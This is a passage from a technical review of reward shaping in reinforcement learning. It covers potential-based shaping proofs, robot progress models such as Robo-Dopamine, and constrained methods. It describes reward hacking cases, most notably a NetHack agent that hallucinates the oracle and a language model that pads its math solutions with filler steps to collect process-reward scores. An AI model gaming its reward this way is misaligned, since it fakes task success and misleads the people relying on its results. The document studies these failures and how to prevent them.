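An asterisk marks the two predictions made after training. The small rise in the fifth row is no larger than the rise under true completion. The seven predictions made before training are good evidence for the rule, but the nine studies are not independent. They cover two tasks and three starting policies, and eight of them use some form of Robometer's scores.

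### Failures that the check can miss

Comparing average scores by outcome shows that a reward model overrates a particular failure only if someone has given that failure its own label beforehand. Luo and colleagues knew that the robot might open the wrong drawer, so they labelled that outcome separately. If they had divided rollouts only into successes and failures, the average for all failures would have hidden the high scores for the wrong drawer. The benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues provides a useful starting list of situations to label: the robot makes the right movement without any effect, uses the wrong object or destination, or achieves the goal and then undoes it. It also covers camera views that show too little of the scene to judge the result. A developer can also watch the failed rollouts with the highest scores and create a new label for any mistake that recurs.

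To be detected, the failure must also occur in the initial rollouts. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 attempts has a 40% chance of appearing in 512 rollouts, and about 3,000 rollouts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The trick Xu and Denil observed, in which the arm blocks the camera's view of the objects, may never occur before training begins. Relearning can reveal such tricks, but it requires a full training run.

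Staging the failures takes less work. An operator can press the peg against the board beside the hole, wedge it at the rim or hold the gripper in front of the camera, and then compare the reward model's scores for these recordings with the initial policy's average score. Training would reinforce any staged failure that scores well above that average if the policy ever produced it.

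## Adding the learned reward to the task reward

If a developer adds a progress model's scores to the task reward, the best policy may be to stop just short of the goal, even if the model is perfect. Whether this happens depends on the weight of the learned reward, the discount factor and what ends a rollout.

### How much weight is too much

Take the peg task again, with a perfect progress model and γ = 0.99. The reward for each step is

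task reward + w · progress

where w is a weight and progress is the score of the state that the step leads to. Progress rises by 0.05 per step, so a direct insertion takes 20 steps. Seating the peg pays a task reward of 1 and ends the rollout. Another policy makes the same first 18 moves and then holds the peg still at a progress of 0.9.

Up to that point the two policies earn the same. From step 19 on, the finishing policy earns 0.95w and then, one step later, 1 + w. With discounting this makes 0.95w + 0.99(1 + w) = 0.99 + 1.94w. The hovering policy earns 0.9w per step without end, which adds up to 0.9w/(1 − 0.99) = 90w. Hovering is better if

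90w > 0.99 + 1.94w, that is, if w > 0.0112

With a weight of 1, which seems natural because both rewards then range from 0 to 1, hovering earns about 83 over the whole rollout and finishing earns about 10. Stopping every rollout after 150 steps only raises the threshold, the weight above which hovering earns more than finishing, to 0.015. The discount factor has a larger effect. Without a time limit, the threshold is about 0.035 for γ = 0.97 and 0.0011 for γ = 0.999, so a weight that works with one discount factor can fail with another.

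Even a weight as small as w = 0.01 gives the policy guidance before its first success, when it has no other reward to follow. But this weight can still lead to hovering, although it is below the threshold of 0.0112, because that threshold holds only if the last moves always succeed. An unskilled policy may seat the peg in one attempt out of 20 and otherwise drop it for good. With w = 0.01, hovering is then worth 0.9 and trying to finish about 0.06. Training would push this policy towards hovering, even though it can only get better at insertion by attempting it.

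Subtracting 1 from the progress score makes the learned reward negative whenever the score is below 1, so hovering at 0.9 loses 0.1w per step. The policy then benefits from ending the rollout early by any means. If a collision ends the rollout, crashing on the first step earns more than finishing the task once w exceeds about 0.1. Letting the rollout continue after success, without subtracting 1, also removes the incentive to hover, because the policy earns w per step with the peg seated and only 0.9w while hovering. However, the robot then spends much of its training time holding a peg it has already inserted.

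### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

Rewards for moving in the right direction can fail too. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent from 1998 that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach without reaching the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces such failures to added rewards that lack the potential-based form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

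The proof that this form is safe is short. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and the rollout never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which no action can change.

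The same sum works from any later state. Let Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the best even if Φ is inaccurate.

In the peg example, let Φ be the progress score, set to 0 once the rollout ends. Hovering at 0.9 now earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9. Finishing from there earns 0.0405 on the first step and 0.05 on the second, for a discounted total of 0.09. Finishing therefore earns 0.99 more than hovering. This difference is exactly the discounted task reward, and it would be the same if Φ were a thousand times larger.

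Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. A plain sum with w = 0.01 is safe for a robot that always completes the insertion, but only because of facts about that task.

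The guarantee covers the best policy, not the time it takes to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its table of Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values of states, and a bad guess can slow learning. If a progress model gives 0.95 to a peg pressed against the board, moving there from a state at 0.5 adds a shaping reward of 0.44. Staying there subtracts only about 0.01 per step, so the discounted total stays positive for about 60 steps.

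Experiments confirm that safe shaping can fail to help. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) trained policies on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered dense rewards. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and training on the dense reward alone did better than both. However, they used the dense rewards as potentials. Such rewards can include penalties for actions, which are poor measures of a state's value, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to estimate progress.

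### Where practice departs from the proof

The proof assumes that the rollout never ends, but real rollouts do. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) then stays in the total reward, and the policy influences the final state s_N. Suppose the peg's progress is 0.9 with one step left before the time limit. The robot can hold still or try an insertion that succeeds with probability p and otherwise drops the peg to a progress of 0. Under the task reward, it should try whenever p is above zero. If the final potential stays in the total, holding still is worth 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89 and trying is worth p(1 + 0.99), so the best policy tries only if p exceeds about 0.45.

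*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) removes the term by setting the potential to zero at the end of every rollout. A rollout that times out with the peg at a potential of 0.9 then receives −0.9 on its last step. This cancels the credit the policy received along the way without succeeding, though it looks like a bug in a training log. If the time limit is only an interruption and the algorithm estimates the last state's value as though the rollout continued, the potential should keep its normal value, because that estimate already includes −Φ(s_N).

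An algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead leaves a similar term in its objective, as Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning does on purpose.

The cancellation also requires a state's potential to be the same when the robot enters the state and when it leaves. A potential may change with time, and Forbes and colleagues cite a proof from 2012 for that case, as long as both terms use the matching values. Stored data can cause a mismatch, because many robot algorithms keep old steps and reuse them. If the developer retrains the progress model and the score of a state drops from 0.5 to 0.3, old steps still add 0.5 for entering the state, while new steps subtract only 0.3 for leaving it. The difference of about 0.2 does not cancel, so a loop through that state can produce a net positive reward. Recomputing the stored shaping rewards after each update removes the mismatch.

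In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) studied a potential that changes at every training step because it is the learner's own current value estimate multiplied by a factor η. For a learner with a table of values, they proved convergence if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of only 0.005 when γ = 0.99. In 40 Atari games, where a neural network replaced the table, a factor of about 2 gave the best overall results. That factor is far outside the range the proof covers, so the method helped without a guarantee of convergence.

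Potentials that depend on history are harder to use. A progress model that reads a whole video may give the same final image different scores depending on what came before. The sum over a rollout still telescopes, and Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies remain the best if the potential meets a condition at the end of the rollout and does not depend on future actions. But the current image alone does not determine which potential the next step will subtract. A value network that receives only that image learns an average over histories, so a route that reaches the image with an unusually high score looks better than it is.

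In 2015, researchers proposed a way to convert arbitrary rewards into potentials that depend on actions as well as states, with a guarantee that adding them would preserve the original objective. According to Forbes and colleagues, later work proved that the guarantee holds only for the first action of a rollout. That work proposed a replacement that gradually reduces the added reward to zero during training, which restores the original objective but also removes the guidance.

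### Robo-Dopamine's progress model

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a robot learning system around potential-based shaping. The potential comes from a vision-language model that compares images from several cameras before and after a change, given the task description and example images of the start and the goal. The model outputs a *hop*, a number from −1 to 1.

A positive hop is the share of the remaining distance that the robot has covered, and a negative hop is the share of earlier progress that it has lost:

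hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for progress

hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for setbacks

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5, and falling from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.5. A hop can never cover more than the remaining progress or lose more than the progress already made, so progress calculated from successive hops always stays between 0 and 1. A sum of predicted differences could drift outside that range.

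To label progress, people marked the boundaries between subtasks in expert videos, and the researchers sampled the same number of moments from each subtask. A slow alignment therefore counts for as much progress as a quick approach, which avoids part of the problem with elapsed time. The examples of setbacks are pairs of frames in reverse order, as in ReWiND, so they also leave out failures that do not look like a success played backwards. The training set has 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulator and human video. The researchers balanced it across hop sizes and time gaps, and added pairs with almost no change so that the model would learn to output zero for them.

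During policy training, the system averages three estimates of progress. One adds the latest hop to the previous estimate, one measures the hop from the start image, and one measures the hop back from the goal image. The first follows small movements well but accumulates errors, while the other two do not drift.

Tan and colleagues also describe an optional check for unfamiliar states. If the estimate from the start, F, and the estimate from the goal, B, disagree, the system trusts them less:

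c = exp(−α · D²), with D = |B − F| / (average of B and F)

new Φ = old Φ + (c/2) · (average of B and F − old Φ + latest increment)

The simulated experiments used α = 20. With that value, estimates of 0.72 and 0.68 give a trust weight c of 0.94, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give only 0.0015, so the progress value hardly changes.

The check catches only errors on which the two estimates differ. Both come from the same network and the same images, so if a peg pressed against the board looks inserted, both may be close to 1. Xu and Denil's ensemble failed for the same reason when all of its members overrated a state. Freezing the estimate also means that a robot that drops the peg in an unfamiliar pose can keep its earlier progress estimate. And since the new estimate depends on the old one, the potential depends on history. The same image can have a progress of 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how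 the robot got there. The simple average also depends on history, through its first component. Tan and colleagues' guarantee assumes a potential that depends on the state alone.

### When progress increments lead to stagnation

Tan and colleagues argue against a simpler reward, the undiscounted increment Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If training nevertheless discounts the return, the terms no longer cancel. Collecting the terms for each state gives

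−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Apart from the constant, this is a discounted sum of progress scores. Tan and colleagues conclude that the policy will go to a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task.

The formula is right, but the conclusion needs another assumption. The finished state has the highest progress of all. From 0.9, a certain finish earns an increment of 0.1, while hovering earns nothing, so the policy should finish. Stagnation becomes attractive when the last move is risky. If it succeeds with probability p and failure loses all progress for good, trying is worth

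0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = p − 0.9

The best policy therefore tries only if p exceeds 0.9. Under potential-based shaping with a task reward of 1 and a final potential of 0, trying is also worth p − 0.9, but hovering is now worth −0.9 in total. Trying is therefore better than hovering whenever there is any chance of success.

The threshold is lower if the robot can start again after a failure. The following values assume γ = 0.99 and, in the last column, a robot that needs 18 steps to get back to 0.9:

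| Reward | Lowest p worth trying if failure is final | Lowest p worth trying if the robot can start again |
|---|---|---|
| Increments only | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Task reward plus increments | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | any p above 0 | any p above 0 |

Undiscounted increments are thus much less dangerous than a plain sum of progress scores. They do the most harm in delicate tasks where a failed last move has serious consequences, such as precise insertion. Tan and colleagues test several insertion tasks.

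Their ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, cover three real tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Progress from successive hops only | 70.0% |
| Progress from the start image only | 65.7% |
| Progress from the goal image only | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

Without the invariant shaping, the robot reached good-enough states and stayed there, as the argument implies for risky moves. The 43.7-point loss is the largest in the table and the best evidence from hardware that the form of the added reward matters as well as its accuracy.

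Adaptation means training the progress model further on a single human demonstration of the new task. According to Tan and colleagues, the drop to 63.2% occurred because the unadapted model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones in unfamiliar situations. If shaping cannot change the best policy, such errors should only slow learning, but when a robot has about an hour of practice, slow learning is hard to distinguish from a low final success rate.

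The main experiments fit this view. Over ten simulated tasks, the success rate was 81.0% with the full system and 79.9% with a sparse reward, but the full system reached 80% of its final success rate in 395 rollouts, compared with 560 for the sparse reward. Over eight real tasks, such as capping a pen and closing a zip, the success rate was 95.2% with the full system and 68.0% with a sparse reward. A person could correct the robot in the real experiments, so the learned reward did not produce these results alone.

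### When the reward model also decides success

Robo-Dopamine's total reward is

r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Tan and colleagues call the first part the gold reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. To let the robot train without constant supervision, they treat the task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. The gold reward is therefore a threshold on the same learned score that supplies the potential.

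The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the best policy for r_gold, even if that policy doesn't complete the task. If the progress model gives 0.96 to a peg pressed against the board, r_gold is 1 in that state, and pressing the peg against the board may be the best policy under r_gold. Shaping then preserves the wrong goal. The same false positive would do far less damage if it affected only the potential, because the policy would later lose the reward it gained by reaching that state.

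The paper's proof also takes the rollout length to infinity. If the rollout instead stops when progress passes 0.95 and the final potential is not set to zero, the potential adds nearly 1 to the gold reward at the last step. A false positive then receives almost twice the intended reward.

Tan and colleagues tested how well the model judges outcomes on 180 real rollouts of clearing a table, stacking and folding. It correctly classified 167 as successes, partial successes or failures. The test used a different rule, based on final progress and average progress over the last third of the rollout, so it does not measure the false-positive rate at the 0.95 threshold. Policy training could also make false positives more common, since it favours any rollout that crosses the threshold.

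A developer can keep the learned potential and get the task reward from a separate source, such as a force sensor, a person pressing a button or a success classifier trained on near misses. Errors in the potential then mostly make training slower. The task reward needs the most careful testing, because the policy will maximise whatever earns that reward.

### Forbidding a loss of task reward

Potential-based shaping restricts the form of the added reward. Constrained methods accept any form and restrict the result. They maximise

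J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_ref)

where J is the expected discounted task reward, H is the same quantity for the added reward, and π_ref is a reference policy. In practice, the policy trains on

(1 + α) · task reward + added reward

The multiplier α rises while the policy earns less task reward than the reference and falls while it earns more. For the hovering peg with w = 1, finishing becomes the better choice once α passes about 88. We don't need to know this threshold beforehand, because α keeps rising as long as the reference earns more task reward.

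*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called EIPO. The added reward is an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small demonstration, the goal is at the top of a map, and objects in a corridor at the bottom change position in every rollout. An agent trained on the plain sum of the task reward and the bonus kept exploring the corridor and did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

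Ideally, EIPO would require a policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Since that amount is unknown, the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the reference. Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games and estimated a 65% probability that it would beat training on the game score alone, with a 95% interval from 62% to 67%. For the plain sum with a fixed weight, the probability was 49%.

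EIPO also did better than a fixed weight tuned separately for each of several games. The multiplier usually rose during training, so the agent explored first and then concentrated on the score, but in some games the multiplier fell. EIPO also outperformed a schedule that steadily reduced the bonus in every game. Its gains were less consistent with another exploration bonus.

For robot tasks, Lee, Hong and Agrawal's method, HEPO, requires the policy to do at least as well as a reference policy trained only on the dense reward, instead of one trained only on the sparse task reward. A policy trained only on a sparse task reward often learns nothing, and then the constraint has no effect. Each policy collects half of the rollouts, and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no extra data.

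On the 29 simulated tasks, HEPO had a 62% probability of beating training on the dense reward alone, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. EIPO and training on a weighted sum of the two rewards both did slightly worse than training on the dense reward alone.

In another experiment, twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away. The researchers scaled the scores so that 1 matched a policy trained on the expert-written reward, and averaged the middle half of the runs. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44, HEPO scored 0.94 and potential-based shaping scored 0.00. HEPO was clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards. The comparison did not include a plain sum of the task reward and the students' rewards, so part of HEPO's gain over the students'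 rewards alone may come simply from including the task reward.

HEPO's constraint would not stop the robot from hovering the peg. A reference policy trained only on progress scores would itself hover and earn no task reward, so another hovering policy would satisfy the constraint and α would not rise. EIPO's reference policy protects against hovering only if it has learned to seat the peg from the sparse reward, in which case the robot hardly needed the dense one. The constraint requires the robot to do at least as well as the reference policy, which is much weaker than preserving the best policy. Lee, Hong and Agrawal acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy.

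Both methods also have to estimate the task reward of two policies throughout training, so they need a reliable success signal. On a real robot, HEPO would collect half of its rollouts with a policy that maximises only the learned reward, the policy most likely to exploit that reward's errors.

### Learning a correction to an imperfect reward

Shaping and constraints both assume that someone can measure the task reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider the case where nobody can. They start from a *prior reward*, such as a hand-written guess or a reward learned from demonstrations, and train a network to correct it:

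reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior stays fixed, and the network learns the correction from comparisons between short clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula on the sum of the two. Cao and colleagues derive this method from the assumption that the true reward is probably close to the prior, so they limit the size of the correction. Training one network first on demonstrations and then on preferences was much less stable, and reached 20% success on a button-pressing task where the fixed prior with a correction reached 100%.

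In five simulated tasks, a program compared the clips according to the true reward. The average success rate over training was 64.4% for PEBBLE, a standard preference method without a prior, and 77.8% with a prior based on the distances from gripper to object and from object to target. Training on the true reward gave 89.0%. A prior based only on the distance from gripper to object gave 76.3%, almost as much as using both distances, while one based only on the distance from object to target gave 69.9%. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior should guide the first stage of a task, because the policy cannot learn the later stages until it reaches them.

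The correction can overcome a badly wrong prior. When the researchers reversed the prior's sign, policies still learned to succeed, although in one task they learned more slowly than with no prior. Mistakes in the comparisons did more harm. Flipping 10% of the comparison labels reduced average success at pressing a button from 88.1% to 33.4% with the prior, and from 70.6% to 18.4% without it.

Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm. When the arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, the policy trained with a prior succeeded in 95% of 60 attempts, and PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. When the arm had to push the cube, the policy trained with a prior succeeded 95% of the time and PEBBLE's policy 90%. Markers gave the cube's position and a program supplied the preferences in simulation, so the experiment tests whether the policies transfer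 to a real arm, not whether the reward model works on real images.

A developer could use a general progress model as the prior, then use comparisons between clips of their own robot to learn a correction that identifies the right drawer. The paper does not test this. The correction would also not solve the hovering problem, because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot rule out a positive reward at every step.

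## Experiments in which an added reward changed what was learned

The hovering peg example shows by calculation that adding two rewards can make the wrong policy optimal. This has also happened in real training runs, for instance when researchers added a score for every reasoning step to the reward for a correct answer. In other experiments, mostly with video games, the added reward changed which policy the training algorithm found, whether or not it changed which policy was optimal. Potential-based shaping prevents only the first problem, a change in which policy is optimal.

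### The hallucinated oracle

NetHack is a text-based video game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. Each game has a newly generated dungeon. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the language model Llama 2 to create a dense reward for NetHack. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10 to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from agents at many stages of training and asked Llama 2 which message in a pair was the better sign of progress. The model could also decline to choose. The prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs.

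They then trained a reward network on 500,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating an undecided answer as an even chance. The network receives only the message, not the rest of the screen. Its scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and messages in the lower half get no reward. The reward for any other message is

score / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, so repeating a message forever earns little more than seeing it once. This removes the incentive to hover. When the researchers left out the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops around armour and weapons that its available actions did not let it use.

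On the task of maximising the game score, an agent trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon, where new levels bring points but also stronger monsters. An agent trained on the learned reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and ended with a higher score. Training on the sum of the two rewards, weighted about equally, produced the highest score. Giving the game score a larger weight in the sum lowered the final score.

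The *oracle task* turned out differently. The agent receives a reward of 50 when it finds the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded. With the learned reward added, agents succeeded in about 30% of games, the first real progress on this task without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They had learned the following trick:

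1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. It now hallucinates, so that monsters look like characters from other parts of the game.
3. It finds another monster and stays close to it without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
4. The monster's appearance changes from time to time. If it looks like the oracle before the agent dies or the hallucination ends, the program records a success, because it checks only whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle.

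Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent is trained on both. The term describes what they observed, but the fault is in the task reward, which is the same whether the oracle is real or hallucinated. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not exploit this fault because it never got far enough to earn any reward. With the learned reward, the agent learned to survive and fight. Some of the messages with the highest learned rewards were about a kill or a corpse the agent could eat, which probably made the trick easier to find.

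The weights also show that the agent did not give up task reward to earn learned reward. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and the learned reward by 0.1, so finding the oracle was worth 500, while a message two standard deviations above the mean was worth 0.2. Potential-based shaping would not have ruled out hallucinating, because it counts as success under this task reward.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often. In the other experiment, the researchers kept the faulty task reward and reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning much. The agent trained with the new prompt went down the dungeon and found the real oracle. The learned reward therefore influenced which of two ways of earning the task reward the agent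 found. This would have been hard to predict from other tests, because the two prompts led to similar results on the game score.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, ONI, which doesn't need messages collected in advance. A language model labels messages from the agent's own games during training, and ONI updates the reward at the same time. The best version, which classifies messages as helpful or unhelpful, matched Motif on the game score and on two tasks that involve reaching deeper levels, but did somewhat worse on the oracle task.

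Zheng and colleagues include the oracle task for completeness but acknowledge that agents can hack it. Its success rates do not distinguish reaching the oracle from hallucinating it, so a lower rate could mean only that agents hallucinated the oracle less often.

The comparisons with Motif also confirm that limiting repeated rewards is important. One alternative reward measured how similar the words of a message were to the words of the goal. It came close to Motif when divided by N³, but success fell to zero on all three sparse tasks when the division was removed. This reward also produced nearly identical agents for two opposite goals whose descriptions share most of their words: collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold.

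### Repeated reasoning steps

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes a series of steps and then an answer, which a program can check. The reward for a correct answer is sparse. To make it denser, practitioners can add the output of a *process reward model*, which gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this combination. Apart from a KL penalty, the total reward for a solution was

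5 · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + sum of the step scores

The starting model was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and kept falling after that. The model filled its solutions with short steps that did not help solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji.

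Every score is positive, so every additional step raises the total. In one solution, vague steps such as "Understand pattern" scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The reward model gave later steps such as "Step nothing" only 0.12 to 0.20, but the solution's total was still 146.42. At these weights, six steps with a score of 0.95 add more to the total than a correct answer does, and so do 39 steps with a score of 0.13. The policy had learned to collect reward by adding steps, much like the robots in Robo-Dopamine's ablation that stopped in good-enough states.

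The way the researchers labelled the training data may have contributed. They had another language model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This label measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step made progress, so a sentence that only restates the problem can easily be labelled correct.

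Gao and colleagues first examined two standard remedies on solutions into which they had inserted repetitions. Subtracting a penalty for each step, or dividing the scores by the number of steps, could still leave a repetitive solution with a higher total than the original. They then proposed two other changes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

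clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for the answer already covers it.

Here is an invented solution with five steps and η = 0.8:

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
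| 3 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.85 | −0.50 | 0.90 |

If the model inserts ten filler steps before the last one, each with a score of 0.9, the plain sum rises from 3.85 to 12.85, while the Clip and Delta totals stay the same. If the filler steps score 0.13 instead, the plain sum still rises, to 5.15. The Clip total falls to −7.2 because each filler step subtracts 0.67, and the Delta total remains at 0.90. The Delta total always equals the score of the first step because the other scores cancel.

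Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order and does not have the same guarantee. From any step before the last, the total remaining reward is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. The policy therefore gains nothing from the scores of later steps, but it can still gain by choosing a step that scores higher. With a weight of 5 on the answer, a step that scores 0.3 higher makes up for a drop of 6 percentage points in the chance of answering correctly. Clip instead favours solutions with fewer steps if some steps are likely to score below the threshold, because its rewards are never positive.

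The two changes prevented the collapse, but they improved only slightly on the reward for correct answers alone:

| Reward | Accuracy with the likeliest tokens | Accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the differences in the first column could be due to chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger when tokens are sampled randomly. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with six language models, and using both changes raised sampling accuracy on MATH for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When the models always chose the most likely token, five improved by less than a point each and one got slightly worse.

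They also tried an *outcome reward model*, which predicts whether the finished answer is correct. Adding it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.57%. The program already checks the answer, so a learned estimate of correctness adds no information, whereas a step score provides information that the checker lacks.

A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among several solutions or guiding a search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. In reinforcement learning, outcome rewards can work better, and process rewards can lead to severe reward hacking. The survey suggests that step scores are noisier because there are too few labelled steps. More labels would not remove the incentive to add steps, however, because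 even accurate scores create it.

Learned rewards have also had successes. The survey concludes that stronger reward models can support further gains in reasoning through reinforcement learning, and the developers of Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath used learned rewards in training. Gao and colleagues point out, though, that it was unclear how much those rewards had added beyond checking the answers. They isolated this contribution in their own comparison and found it to be small.

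*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a further difficulty in text generation, where the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible states by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. Training can therefore easily lead the policy to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and even small changes of wording can shift the scores considerably.

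### False positives in vision-language rewards

A vision-language model can supply a dense reward by comparing what an agent does with a written instruction. It represents the images and the text as arrows in the same space and measures the angle between them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, added such rewards to sparse task rewards in three games. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with ladders, ropes and locked doors. In the Minigrid task, an agent has to touch objects in a given order, and in Crafter it has to survive and gather materials. The researchers gave the agent a list of instructions for each game and fine-tuned the vision-language model on expert play. The results below combine the success rates on all the subtasks in a game, and higher is better:

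| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language score of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language score of recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the vision-language rewards than with the sparse reward alone, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was tiny. An exploration bonus, which uses no information about the task, did better. In Crafter, part of the drop came from the instructions themselves. They were a fixed sequence leading to mining a diamond and did not cover situations such as a zombie attack.

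In tests, the reward model produced many false positives. It gave high scores to videos played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added and to pairs of subtasks in the wrong order, even though the researchers had included similar altered examples as negatives in its training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. False positives could also move an agent on to the next instruction before it had carried out the current one, because the system advanced once the agent had collected a total reward of 2 for an instruction.

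In Crafter, up to 98% of the examples the model accepted in a held-out test were correct. That figure depends on how common correct examples are. If an agent completes a subtask once in 1,000 steps and the model wrongly rewards 1% of the other steps, the agent receives about ten false rewards for every true one.

To separate scoring errors from other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with rewards computed from the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. All the agents in this comparison also had an exploration bonus:

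| Added reward for subgoals | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct rewards, in the right order | 100% |
| Small extra rewards for coming near a subgoal | 73.3% |
| Rewards for subgoals in any order | 16.7% |

An agent with no subgoal rewards receives the same rewards as one whose reward model misses every subgoal, so the first row represents the worst case of false negatives. Both kinds of false positive did more harm than this worst case. When the order did not matter, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, which was to walk to the door, but they did not have the key to open it. Completing all the subgoals would still have earned the largest total reward, so the best policy was still the right one, but the agents rarely found it within the training budget.

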